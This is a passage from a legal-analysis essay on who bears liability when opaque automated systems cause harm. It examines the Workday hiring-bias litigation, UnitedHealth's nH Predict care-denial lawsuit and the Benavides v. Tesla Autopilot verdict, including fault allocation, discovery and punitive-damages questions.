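Some of the best evidence on that may remain unavailable. In May 2026 a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, refused to make Workday hand over the data from its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege covered the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. The following month a Workday spokesperson told Reuters that the company rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. That may well be true, but the plaintiffs can't use the test data to check it. The obstacle is legal privilege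 rather than the tools' complexity, since somebody has measured how they perform and the law lets Workday keep the results private.

In its latest filings, dated 10 November, Workday asks Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective. The company also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

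Another of its points could damage the plaintiffs' case: they describe the same rejections and unanswered applications from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not, and a feature that was off can't have rejected anyone. This shows that both groups of employers turned people down, but not that they did so at the same rate or turned down the same kinds of people. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

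### How an employer can control an agent it cannot understand

The agency theory has a weak spot, which matters particularly for opaque systems. The objection goes like this:

1. The statutes don't define "agent", and American courts normally give an undefined legal term its traditional meaning in case law.
2. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of that case law, requires the principal (here the employer) to agree that the agent will act for it. The agent must then act on the principal's behalf, be subject to its control, and accept the role or carry it out.
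3. An employer cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules or supervise them as they run.
4. The employer therefore does not control Workday, so Workday is not its agent and the statutes don't reach it.

If this were right, a vendor could protect itself by making its product harder to understand. Diamantis's control-and-benefit test runs into the same difficulty.

Chang accepts the third step but denies that the fourth follows. The deciding question is whether the employer has a right to control the agent, even if it never uses that right. The Restatement also allows for agents whose professional judgment the principal has no right to direct. An employer can cancel its contract with Workday, switch features off, audit the results or overrule a rejection, just as a client who can't follow a tax lawyer's reasoning can still dismiss the lawyer. Chang uses the term "Functional Control Inversion" for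 this arrangement, in which the employer hands over the moment-to-moment screening but keeps the right to take it back.

Workday could not avoid the result by calling itself an independent contractor in its contracts, because courts look at the actual relationship. Applicants also do not have to show the much tighter control that would make Workday an employee. Such control would matter if they were trying to hold the employer vicariously liable, but the statutes make "any agent" liable for its own conduct.

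This seems a good answer to the objection, but it makes the control requirement very easy to meet, since an employer can cancel its email subscription too. Workday differs from the email provider because it allegedly helps choose who gets an interview. Lin's 2024 ruling relies on that difference and doesn't work through the Restatement's requirements.

Lin even treated customers' weak control as a reason to hold Workday liable. An appeals court had earlier refused to hold individual supervisors liable for discrimination, partly because an employer that has to pay damages will soon correct its supervisors' conduct. Lin replied that, on the facts alleged, Workday's customers lack such tight control over its tools, so making Workday liable as well would not be redundant. Martin's argument about opaque systems supports this, since it gives developers more responsibility when users are less able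 to supervise the system. Chang, however, requires employers to have enough control to make Workday their agent. Both can be true if employers control the arrangement but not the individual decisions. A higher court that applies the traditional test more strictly might not accept that.

The theory also gets harder to apply as people become more involved in the decisions. Chang would still treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters review its program's recommendations but almost always follow them. A company that only publishes a free model would not be an agent, because no employer has delegated anything to it. In January 2026 applicants sued another vendor, Eightfold, under consumer-reporting laws instead. Chang suggests they did so because Eightfold's software only makes recommendations to recruiters, though the lawyers may have had other reasons.

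The control problem may matter less for claims under California law. Regulations the state issued in October 2025 define an agent as anyone who performs a traditional employer function on the employer's behalf, including through an automated decision system.

### Workday's account of its software

Workday also disputes the facts the theory depends on. In its 2025 brief against the collective, Workday compared its recruiting product to Microsoft Word, arguing that customers all buy the same software and use it as they like. It said customers can turn off the AI features or ignore them, and that a person can still read every application.

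The brief also gives an innocent explanation for the rejections at odd hours. A customer can set the software to reject anyone unwilling to relocate, and the email may then go out immediately without any AI involved. Workday also pointed out that applicants who complained of rejections outside business hours had not said which time zones they or the employers were in.

The relocation example is strong. On Lin's reasoning, software that only applies a rule the employer has chosen is no different from the spreadsheet, so Workday would not be liable for those rejections. The comparison with Word is less convincing, because Word doesn't grade the people whose CVs are written in it. Lin made a similar point in the US District Court's 2025 order, writing that Workday had failed to explain how its claim not to assess applicants fitted with a tool that rates their skills from "strong" to "low".

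In November Workday made a more serious argument from the same facts. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, each configures the features for itself, and their own recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday argues that a court would therefore have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. If Lin agrees, the agency theory could survive in law but have little practical use. Few people could afford to have an expert examine a scoring program over a single lost job, and the pattern that made Mobley's case plausible would again be split among hundreds of employers.

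### What the employers still owe

Holding the vendor liable doesn't release the employer. Lin started from the rule that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to someone else. An employer that screens people with a biased tool is using a biased practice, no matter who wrote the tool. In *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, Fellows (2026) warns employers not to assume the case is only about vendors, because employers still make most hiring decisions and will probably still be sued over them.

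Employers can defend a selection method by arguing that the needs of the job justify it. For age claims, they can also argue that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Opacity makes these defences harder to use, since a company that can't say which factors produced a score will struggle to show that they were reasonable. So disparate-impact law already makes the company bear some of the consequences of not knowing how its system reached a score, though only after the applicant has proved the disparity and its cause.

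Mobley sued no employer, so his case is unlikely to show how a court would divide an award between employer and vendor. Federal law gives little guidance. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an airline liable for paying women less had no right to contribution from the unions that had negotiated the wages. An employer that pays an entire award under the same statutes may therefore have no claim against its software vendor unless their contract provides one.

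Such contracts usually contain an indemnity clause, which can require either company to cover the other's losses. Chang is content with this, because the law holds whoever really made the decision liable and the two companies can then bargain over who finally pays. Fellows advises employers to check what their vendors promise about bias testing, indemnities and access for audits.

That advice is sound for a bank with a legal department, but a company with 40 employees will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms. If those terms require it to reimburse the vendor for any discrimination claim, the vendor pays nothing even when its score was biased. The applicant still gets her money, but the vendor, which is the only company that can fix the score, has less reason to do so.

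### Colorado's rule for the same two companies

Colorado's SB 26-189, signed in May 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027, divides the award between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. It also voids any contract term that makes one company bear the cost of the other's discrimination. The Act creates no private right of action, so a rejected applicant can't sue for a breach of it and has to rely on existing discrimination law.

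The law it replaced, SB 24-205 of 2024, instead required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to give their customers documentation about a system's risks, and deployers had to run a risk-management programme and carry out impact assessments. A company that met these requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, and it had no rule for dividing an award between developer and deployer.

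The 2024 law thus combined a negligence standard with a checklist, and applicants could not sue under it either. Colorado postponed it, then replaced it before it took effect.

### Dividing an award that nobody can explain

Suppose the payroll clerk lives in Denver, sues under existing discrimination law after SB 26-189 takes effect, and wins $80,000. According to the records, the program rejected applicants over 50 at twice the rate of younger applicants with similar qualifications, but neither company can explain her score of 41.

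The jury can divide the fault by comparing the choices each company made, even though it can't work out what produced the score of 41. The software firm never checked its scores for differences between age groups, yet told customers the scores were fair. The employer let the program send rejections without anyone reading the files, and did nothing when a recruiter remarked that the shortlisted applicants had become strikingly young. The jury puts 60 percent of the fault on the software firm and 40 percent on the employer, which comes to $48,000 and $32,000.

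The licence requires the employer to reimburse the software firm for any discrimination claim. If that clause were valid, the employer would bear the whole $80,000. Under SB 26-189, the software firm can't use it to recover the $48,000.

| | Software firm bears | Employer bears | Clerk goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reimbursement clause valid, both companies solvent | $0 | $80,000 | $0 |
| SB 26-189, both companies solvent | $48,000 | $32,000 | $0 |
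| SB 26-189 with proportionate liability, software firm insolvent | $0 | $32,000 | $48,000 |
| Full responsibility, software firm insolvent | $0 | $80,000 | $0 |

The third row assumes proportionate liability, Colorado's usual rule for civil wrongs. Under that rule, the clerk would lose $48,000 because the employer had chosen a vendor that went bankrupt. Full responsibility would protect her from that loss, but it would also let the companies shift the cost between themselves by contract, so Colorado is stricter than full responsibility on cost-shifting.

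Dividing an award by fault is awkward when liability didn't depend on fault. Suppose both companies had tested the program carefully, but a disparity arose from a combination of factors that neither test was designed to catch. Both might still be liable for disparate impact, but the jury would have no carelessness to compare. It might divide the award according to who controlled each step, or split it in half.

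If there is carelessness to compare, each company will want to show the jury how thoroughly it tested the software. A company that has kept its test results privileged, as Workday has, would then have to choose between disclosing them and not using them, because courts generally don't let a party rely on privileged material while withholding it from the other side.

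## UnitedHealth's care predictions: when the company says a human decided

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which has been before a federal court in Minnesota since November 2023, elderly patients and their families say that a program used by the American health insurer, nH Predict, cut off payment for nursing care. The company replies that doctors made those decisions and that the program only helped staff to plan. If the company is right, there was no opaque algorithmic decision to answer for, so the question of how to divide the blame, which Workday and its customers may face, does not arise.

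### From a prediction to a denial

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that older Americans can choose instead of the government's Medicare coverage. When a member leaves hospital after a bad fracture, the plan may pay for some weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. The insurer reviews the need for this care before or during the stay, so a denial can end treatment partway through, and the patient must then leave or pay. The plaintiffs say their own costs were up to $70,000, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

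nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients. It uses a database of six million people to estimate a length of stay and a target discharge date, according to ACDIS's *UHC sued for unethical use of AI in skilled nursing facility denials*. The firm that runs it, naviHealth, began managing such care for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought the firm in 2020. UnitedHealth therefore has no outside vendor to blame.

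The company's fullest account of the process is in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026):

1. nH Predict estimates how long the patient will stay, how much therapy they will need and where similar patients went afterwards.
2. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to help choose a date for reviewing the patient's need for care.
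3. On that date the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a doctor. Coordinators cannot deny care.
4. The doctor, whom naviHealth calls a medical director, reviews the patient's clinical information and applies Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict.

About 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays, and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors.

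Even on this account, the program could influence the outcome, because it affects when somebody asks whether care should end. Suppose it predicts that a man with a broken hip will need 17 days of care, so the coordinator books a review for day 16 instead of day 23. On day 16 he can barely manage stairs, and a doctor could reasonably decide either to end his care or to continue it. The doctor decides, but without the prediction the review would have taken place a week later. UnitedHealth responds that coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgment.

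The plaintiffs, however, allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians, regardless of what the patient's own doctor recommended, and threatened to fire employees who didn't follow it, according to the summary of their case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The original complaint drew on a Stat News investigation, which according to Healthcare Dive found that the company had pressed employees to deny payment for care beyond the predicted date.

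Gene Lokken, whose estate gives the case its name, went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that he was having physical therapy in early July, that someone appealed on his behalf after the denial, and that it did not cover his later care, but it denies most of the other allegations.

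The plaintiffs also allege that more than 90 percent of appealed denials are reversed. By September 2026, social media posts were describing an AI with a "90% error rate" (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). The reversal rate covers only denials that patients appealed, so it doesn't measure how often the AI is wrong. If an insurer denies 1,000 claims, 20 patients appeal and 18 win, the reversal rate is 90 percent, but nobody has checked the other 980 denials. People with strong cases are also probably more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth disputes the figure and suggests that part of it describes the whole market.

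The company's position has also been unclear. In the 2025 opinion, the judge wrote that the company denied "any use" of nH Predict, but a year later the company was explaining how coordinators use it. "Any use" may just be the judge's shorthand, since in 2023 the company had denied only that it used the program for coverage determinations.

### A promise about who decides

The plaintiffs brought seven claims under state law, including insurance bad faith and unfair competition. Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of them in February 2025 because the federal Medicare Act overrides most state law on Medicare Advantage plans. Deciding under state law whether UnitedHealth had used its program reasonably would have set a standard for something federal rules already govern.

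One of the two surviving claims is that UnitedHealth broke its contracts with members. The other is that it breached the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an unwritten duty not to deprive the other party to a contract of what it bargained for. Both survived because of one sentence in UnitedHealth's plan documents, which told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on their care. Tunheim reasoned that a court need only compare the company's actions with its plan documents to decide whether it broke that promise.

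Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's four-level appeals process. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that neared a final ruling so that no case reached one. At that stage of the lawsuit, he had to assume these allegations were true, and if they were, the appeals were futile.

A contract claim favours the plaintiffs because they would not normally have to prove carelessness to show breach of a promise like this one. If UnitedHealth promised that doctors would make decisions and used a program instead, showing that the program was excellent would be no defence. In that respect the claim resembles full responsibility. But the protection depends on wording the company chose. If it told next year's members that "staff, physicians and automated tools" make decisions, the same conduct would probably no longer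 be a breach.

The sentence also leaves open the hardest question, which is whether a doctor who signs whatever the program suggests has made a decision. UnitedHealth can point to a physician's name on each denial, but the plaintiffs can reply that members were paying for a physician's judgment.

### What the denial rates can show

In October 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers handle care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth denied 10.9 percent of requests for such care in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities in 2022 was nine times the 2019 rate. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, Shannon Elkins, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, cited the report as confirmation that denials more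 than doubled after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but doesn't show that the program caused it. naviHealth brought its own reviewers, training and procedures along with the software, and comparing rates before and after can't separate their effects. The pandemic also distorts the early figures, since many insurers relaxed their approval rules in 2020. The overall rate includes rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where Elkins accepted that naviHealth does not use nH Predict. The figure for skilled nursing facilities avoids this problem.

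The figures also don't match the lawsuit, because the Senate staff counted requests made in advance, while the named patients' cases concern stays already under way. UnitedHealth says that its medical directors have never relied on nH Predict to deny requests made in advance, and that coordinators have not used it for any part of those reviews since May 2023. That wording suggests coordinators did use it for something in the years the Senate staff examined. None of this shows how many of the denials were wrong, but the timing was a good reason to look at the company's records, and Elkins used it as one.

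### What the court made UnitedHealth hand over

During discovery, each side in an American lawsuit must give the other relevant documents. UnitedHealth wanted to limit discovery at first to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases, and then ask for judgment before any further discovery. The court refused in September 2025 because splitting the process would cause delay and duplication, according to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In its March order, the court then went through the plaintiffs' requests one by one.

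| Subject | UnitedHealth had to produce | Elkins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Design | How nH Predict works, its goals and expected benefits, whether its makers meant it to supplant doctors' decisions, and who built it | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to deal with care after hospital, and on projected savings | The group's general value, revenue and profits |
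| Staff | Evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The internal AI review board's documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| Investigations | Documents on government inquiries into nH Predict or other AI used for this care | Internal inquiries into other algorithms |
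| Policies | Procedures and training for skilled nursing facilities since January 2017 | Documents on facilities where naviHealth does not use the program |

UnitedHealth had objected to including records from before July 2019, when it was not yet using nH Predict. Elkins saw that as the reason to include them, since they show how employees worked without the program.

The source code would probably add little on who decided. It might show how the program arrived at 17 days, but not whether a doctor felt free to approve 25. Evidence of that is more likely to be in training slides, bonus schemes and emails to coordinators whose patients stayed too long. If a presentation on the purchase of naviHealth had forecast savings from shorter stays, that would be suggestive too, though an insurer can legitimately save money by ending care that patients don't need.

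The most useful evidence would be a comparison of predictions with decisions. Suppose payment stopped within a day of the predicted date in 900 of 1,000 stays. Doctors might have been following the program, or the program might have been good at predicting when patients would recover. To tell which, the plaintiffs would need to look at patients who recovered more slowly than predicted. If there were 100 of them and doctors extended 85 of their stays, the doctors were evidently reading the files. If they extended only 10, it would be hard to believe that the doctors were making the decisions.

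UnitedHealth has agreed to provide data on the proposed class's claims and a sample of patients' records. An expert may be able to attempt this if those records include the individual predictions, but the order doesn't guarantee that they do.

Elkins drew a sensible line for this contract claim, but it would be the wrong line in a case about why the program made a particular prediction. To prove that nH Predict underestimates how long people who live alone need to stay, the plaintiffs would have to test it, which would require at least some of the data and rules that Elkins withheld.

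Discovery can overcome secrecy, as this order shows, but it is slow and expensive. By February 2026, UnitedHealth's searches had produced some 50,000 documents for review. The order came 28 months after the suit began. The deadline for complying then moved from 30 March to 29 April, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* (2026), and Elkins allowed another short extension in May. The payroll clerk could not afford this kind of litigation over one rejected application. European law has its own disclosure rules for such cases.

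### The argument over money

The later filings of 2026 mostly concern what the plaintiffs lost. In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs say that members overpaid for plans that lacked the promised clinician review, and they want the difference back. Alternatively, they seek compensation for the breach itself.

The first measure suits a class action because every member of the class could claim an overpayment without proving that a doctor would have approved more care. But UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) raises two difficulties. Many members pay no premium, and the filed-rate doctrine bars common-law challenges to rates that a government regulator has approved, as Medicare's regulator does here. Elkins let UnitedHealth add the filed-rate defence on 1 September.

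The case is far from over. When UnitedHealth filed its motion in August, nobody had yet questioned a fact witness under oath. A schedule from May gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for class certification and set December 2027 as the earliest trial date, though later orders have moved some deadlines. Georgetown Law's list of the main filings, which runs to 18 September 2026, contains no ruling on certification or on whether UnitedHealth broke its promise.

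### Whether reviewers catch a program's mistakes

UnitedHealth's defence assumes that a doctor who makes the final decision exercises independent judgment, which research on people who work with algorithms gives some reason to doubt. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government software. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it can make a faulty program look acceptable.

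Some of the evidence comes from an experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They asked more than 500 people online to estimate the risk that criminal defendants would offend or fail to appear in court if released before trial. Participants who saw a computer's risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they were poor at judging how accurate the score was.

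A newer experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), is closer to the payroll clerk's situation. Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 kinds of job from pools that included equally qualified white and non-white applicants. Without advice, participants chose both groups at about the same rate. When a simulated AI strongly favoured one group, they followed its advice about 90 percent of the time.

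But people do sometimes resist bad advice. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made the software display some wrong risk scores. The call workers didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had other information about the families, which evidently contradicted the wrong scores. In the hiring experiment, the candidates were equally qualified, so their CVs gave participants little reason to overrule the AI.

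naviHealth's medical directors resemble the hotline workers more than the online volunteers. They are physicians, they train for eight to twelve weeks, and they have the patient's records. This is a real point in UnitedHealth's favour. But a doctor with good information may still go along with a prediction if there are too many files to read or if disagreeing has a price. None of these studies tested naviHealth's staff, so the records on evaluation and discipline may be the best available evidence. They also bear on Martin's test of whether the people around a system can really correct its mistakes.

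### When the company denies that the system decided

Full responsibility would take away some of UnitedHealth's defences, including the one in its latest answer to the complaint that it acted reasonably and within industry standards. Its main defence would survive, because a rule about harm done by opaque systems applies only if an opaque system did the harm. California's AB 316 wouldn't help here either, because UnitedHealth isn't blaming its software.

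In many disputes, saying that a human decided helps a company less than it seems to. An employer that says a recruiter rejected the payroll clerk is still liable for the recruiter's discrimination, just as the bakery is liable for its driver. The claim hurts UnitedHealth's members more, because the Medicare Act blocks most claims that a doctor's decision was unreasonable, so very little of their lawsuit would remain if doctors did make the decisions.

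A legislature that wanted full responsibility would therefore have to say how much influence a system needs before the rule applies. If the rule covered only decisions with no human involved, a company could avoid it by paying someone to click "approve". But a rule that covered any influence might make a hospital strictly liable because a program had suggested an appointment date.

It might be better to presume that the system decided whenever it scored the person or made a prediction about them beforehand, and let the company prove otherwise. UnitedHealth could then produce the comparison described earlier and show how often its doctors departed from nH Predict when patients recovered slowly. Only the company has these records from the start, and they should help its case if its doctors really do decide for themselves. Green similarly thinks public agencies should have to show evidence that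 human oversight works before they rely on it.

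## Tesla's Autopilot: dividing fault between a company and a driver

UnitedHealth says that humans made its decisions, but those humans are its own staff, so it is responsible for what they do. Tesla makes a similar argument about crashes involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, but it blames its customers. A carmaker is not vicariously liable for its customers, so Tesla owes nothing if the driver alone caused the crash. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami rejected that defence in *Benavides v. Tesla*. It found the driver two thirds at fault but still ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

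### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, partly to help with a 100-mile drive to the Florida Keys that he made two or three times a week. On 25 April he was nearing the end of that drive, with Autopilot steering the car and holding it to 45 mph, the software's limit on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a young couple standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

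McGee told the police that he had looked down. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he also agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, and that driving safely was his job even with Autopilot on. Engineers class Autopilot as a "Level 2" system, meaning the software steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. McGee overrode the speed control by pressing the accelerator, and the dashboard displayed a message that cruise control would not brake, but the car kept steering.

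The car's records also covered the months before the crash. Autopilot switched off for the rest of a drive after warning an inattentive driver three times, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and resume Autopilot, on average within two and a half minutes. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the software.

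One of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash. But Tesla arguably had more power to prevent it over the previous three months, because it could have locked him out of Autopilot for a week instead of a few minutes. It has since adopted a seven-day suspension.

### Three missing features

Judge Beth Bloom let two strict product liability claims go to trial. One was that Autopilot's design was defective, and the other was that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately.

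The judge dismissed two more claims. One alleged a manufacturing defect, meaning a departure from Tesla's intended design. The plaintiffs had no evidence of a defect but asked her to keep the claim open because the technology was new and complex. She refused because they still had to prove a defect, however complex the technology. The other claim, for negligent misrepresentation, failed because the couple had not relied on anything Tesla said. Bystanders usually can't win such a claim for the same reason, whereas Jake Moffatt could win his against Air Canada because he had relied on what the airline told him.

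Florida has two tests for a defective design. The first is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The second is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and whether the product was unreasonably unsafe without it. In applying either test, the jury must consider the state of the art when the product was made. The plaintiffs said the car lacked three features, and Tesla (2025) answered each point in a post-trial motion.

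| Missing feature | The plaintiffs' case | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads ("geofencing") | The manual said that automatic steering was only for highways and similar roads, yet it worked on this two-lane rural road | Of more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only one Cadillac had geofencing, and it was built for hands-free driving |
| A camera watching the driver | The car checked for hands on the wheel, which a driver can keep there while looking at the floor | Only four cars had such cameras at the time |
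| Braking for obstacles outside the lane | The car detected the Tahoe but neither braked nor sounded an alarm | No car in 2019 could have stopped, and one that braked for such objects might also brake for phantom ones |

The braking argument looks the weakest. Tesla challenged the plaintiffs to name a car that would have stopped, and says they never tried to name one. The geofencing argument is stronger because Tesla needed little new technology. Its software already had enough information about the road to hold the car to 45 mph.

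Cause was harder to prove. Geofencing would have switched Autopilot off, but McGee could still have pressed the accelerator and dropped his phone. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, admitted that it would be speculative to say he would have left the phone alone without Autopilot. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had made him complacent. He thought of it as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car. Bloom held that a crash can have several legal causes if each contributed substantially, and left the question to the jury.

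So even these strict-liability claims depended largely on what other carmakers were doing in 2019. If Tesla bore full responsibility, its answers about the state of the art would not matter.

### A manual on a touchscreen

On the second claim, Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn people about a danger as obvious as driving without looking. Bloom thought the relevant danger was instead relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, which she did not think was obvious to everyone.

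The dashboard messages told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but they did not mention what might happen otherwise, so Bloom treated them as instructions instead of warnings. The owner's manual warned of serious injury and death in wording she found clear, but McGee had not read the relevant pages. In Florida that usually defeats a claim, since a better warning in the same place would not have reached him either. But the manual existed only in electronic form, and Cummings testified that its warnings were hard to access. The jury could therefore consider whether it was partly Tesla's fault that he hadn't read them.

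The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with other business groups in support of Tesla's appeal, objects that longer warnings will only teach people to ignore them. That is probably true, but it is also a reason to doubt that a company can get drivers to supervise reliably by telling them to pay attention.

### What Tesla advertised and what the car recorded

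Before McGee bought his car, Tesla had released a commercial with the line "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." Parts of it were staged, and a Tesla crashed during filming. In 2017 the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that in about two years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove.

The evidence that Tesla's marketing influenced McGee is weak. Nobody showed that he saw the commercial or heard Musk, and he did not think Musk's statements had affected his purchase, though he said he had probably watched videos about the car's features, including one in which drivers took their hands off the wheel. The marketing is better evidence of what ordinary buyers expected from Autopilot, and of whether they would have seen the danger of relying on it. Tesla complains that the lawyers used Musk's predictions about future cars to turn the jury against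 a car built in 2019.

The two sides also fought over the crash data. In a Bloomberg podcast whose transcript Tesla attached to its motion, Cummings said that someone had deleted the data and that a forensic specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered it. The data helped to show that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. Tesla replies that these detections came from a "shadow mode", which gathers data for future features and cannot brake or steer. If so, the data doesn't prove that the car could have stopped, but it still shows that the car detected the danger without alerting its driver.

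Tesla says in its motion that Bloom had already rejected the claim that the company withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and that the jury should not have heard about the matter. But in October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations over data it had told the plaintiffs did not exist, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A victim needs such records to prove a defect, and here Tesla controlled them.

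### From $129 million to $243 million

The jury valued the losses at $129 million, which was $20 million more than the plaintiffs' lawyers had requested. Of this, $70 million was for Angulo's injuries and $59 million was for Benavides Leon's parents, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett notes. It found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. Because Florida generally applies proportionate liability, Tesla owes only its own percentage:

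- Tesla's share: 33% of $129 million = $42.57 million
- McGee's share: 67% of $129 million = $86.43 million

McGee settled with the plaintiffs before the trial, so they keep what he agreed to pay but can't collect the rest of his $86.43 million share from Tesla. Unless the settlement was very large, most of that share will go unpaid.

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, against Tesla alone. The total of $242.57 million is nearly twice the whole loss, though the jury had assigned Tesla only a third of the fault. Only $42.57 million of that total is for Tesla's share of the harm. Before the trial, Tesla had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million (Electrek, 2026).

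This was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot. In an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury put no blame on Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. That driver was the plaintiff, whereas Benavides Leon and Angulo had no part in the driving.

### The appeal

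In February 2026 Bloom refused to set the verdict aside. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page (2026) lists the appeal as pending, with the July 2026 briefs as the latest entries.

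Tesla says that McGee alone caused the crash, and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". The business groups call the verdict an "innovation tax". The plaintiffs contend only that a car with Autopilot needs geofencing or a camera, so the groups argue that Tesla might have avoided liability by selling a car with no driver assistance, which could have been less safe for most people. Fortune (2025) reported that other carmakers fear huge liabilities if juries blame them even when drivers act recklessly.

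The plaintiffs can answer that an ordinary car doesn't encourage its driver to look away. If a company adds a feature that changes how people drive, it has some reason to deal with the change. In a statement carried by Newsio (2025), the plaintiffs' lead trial lawyer, Brett Schreiber, called the case one of shared responsibility and said the verdict was an indictment of Tesla's conduct, not of the whole industry.

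Tesla's case against the punitive damages is stronger. Florida allows them against a carmaker only if the plaintiffs prove "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter" by clear and convincing evidence. In early 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to allow them in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, because the software was state of the art, met industry standards and came with repeated warnings.

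Bloom distinguished *Banner* because it had arisen at an earlier stage, with less evidence. In her case, she wrote, a jury could find that Tesla knew of the danger and could have avoided it, as other manufacturers had. After an earlier fatal crash, federal safety investigators had recommended that carmakers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and Tesla did not respond. The plaintiffs say it kept Autopilot available outside those conditions to collect more data and increase its profits. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, replies that the *Banner* plaintiff had also finished gathering evidence, which, if true, would weaken Bloom's distinction.

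The foundation also argues that nobody should punish a manufacturer when someone else was mainly to blame. This seems less convincing. McGee's 67 percent share of the fault means that he behaved worse or contributed more than Tesla, but Tesla could still have been reckless.

Even if the courts uphold some punitive damages, they may reduce the amount. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, but the parties disagree about which compensatory figure to use. The plaintiffs use the full $129 million, which gives a cap of $387 million. Tesla's supporters use only Tesla's share, which gives a cap of $127.71 million. They rely on a 2023 tobacco case in which the Florida Supreme Court compared the punitive award with only the defendant's half of the damages. They also argue that the US Constitution limits the punitive award here to the amount of Tesla's compensatory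 damages.

| If the appeals court | Tesla's share of the loss | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| upholds the judgment | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| caps the punishment at three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
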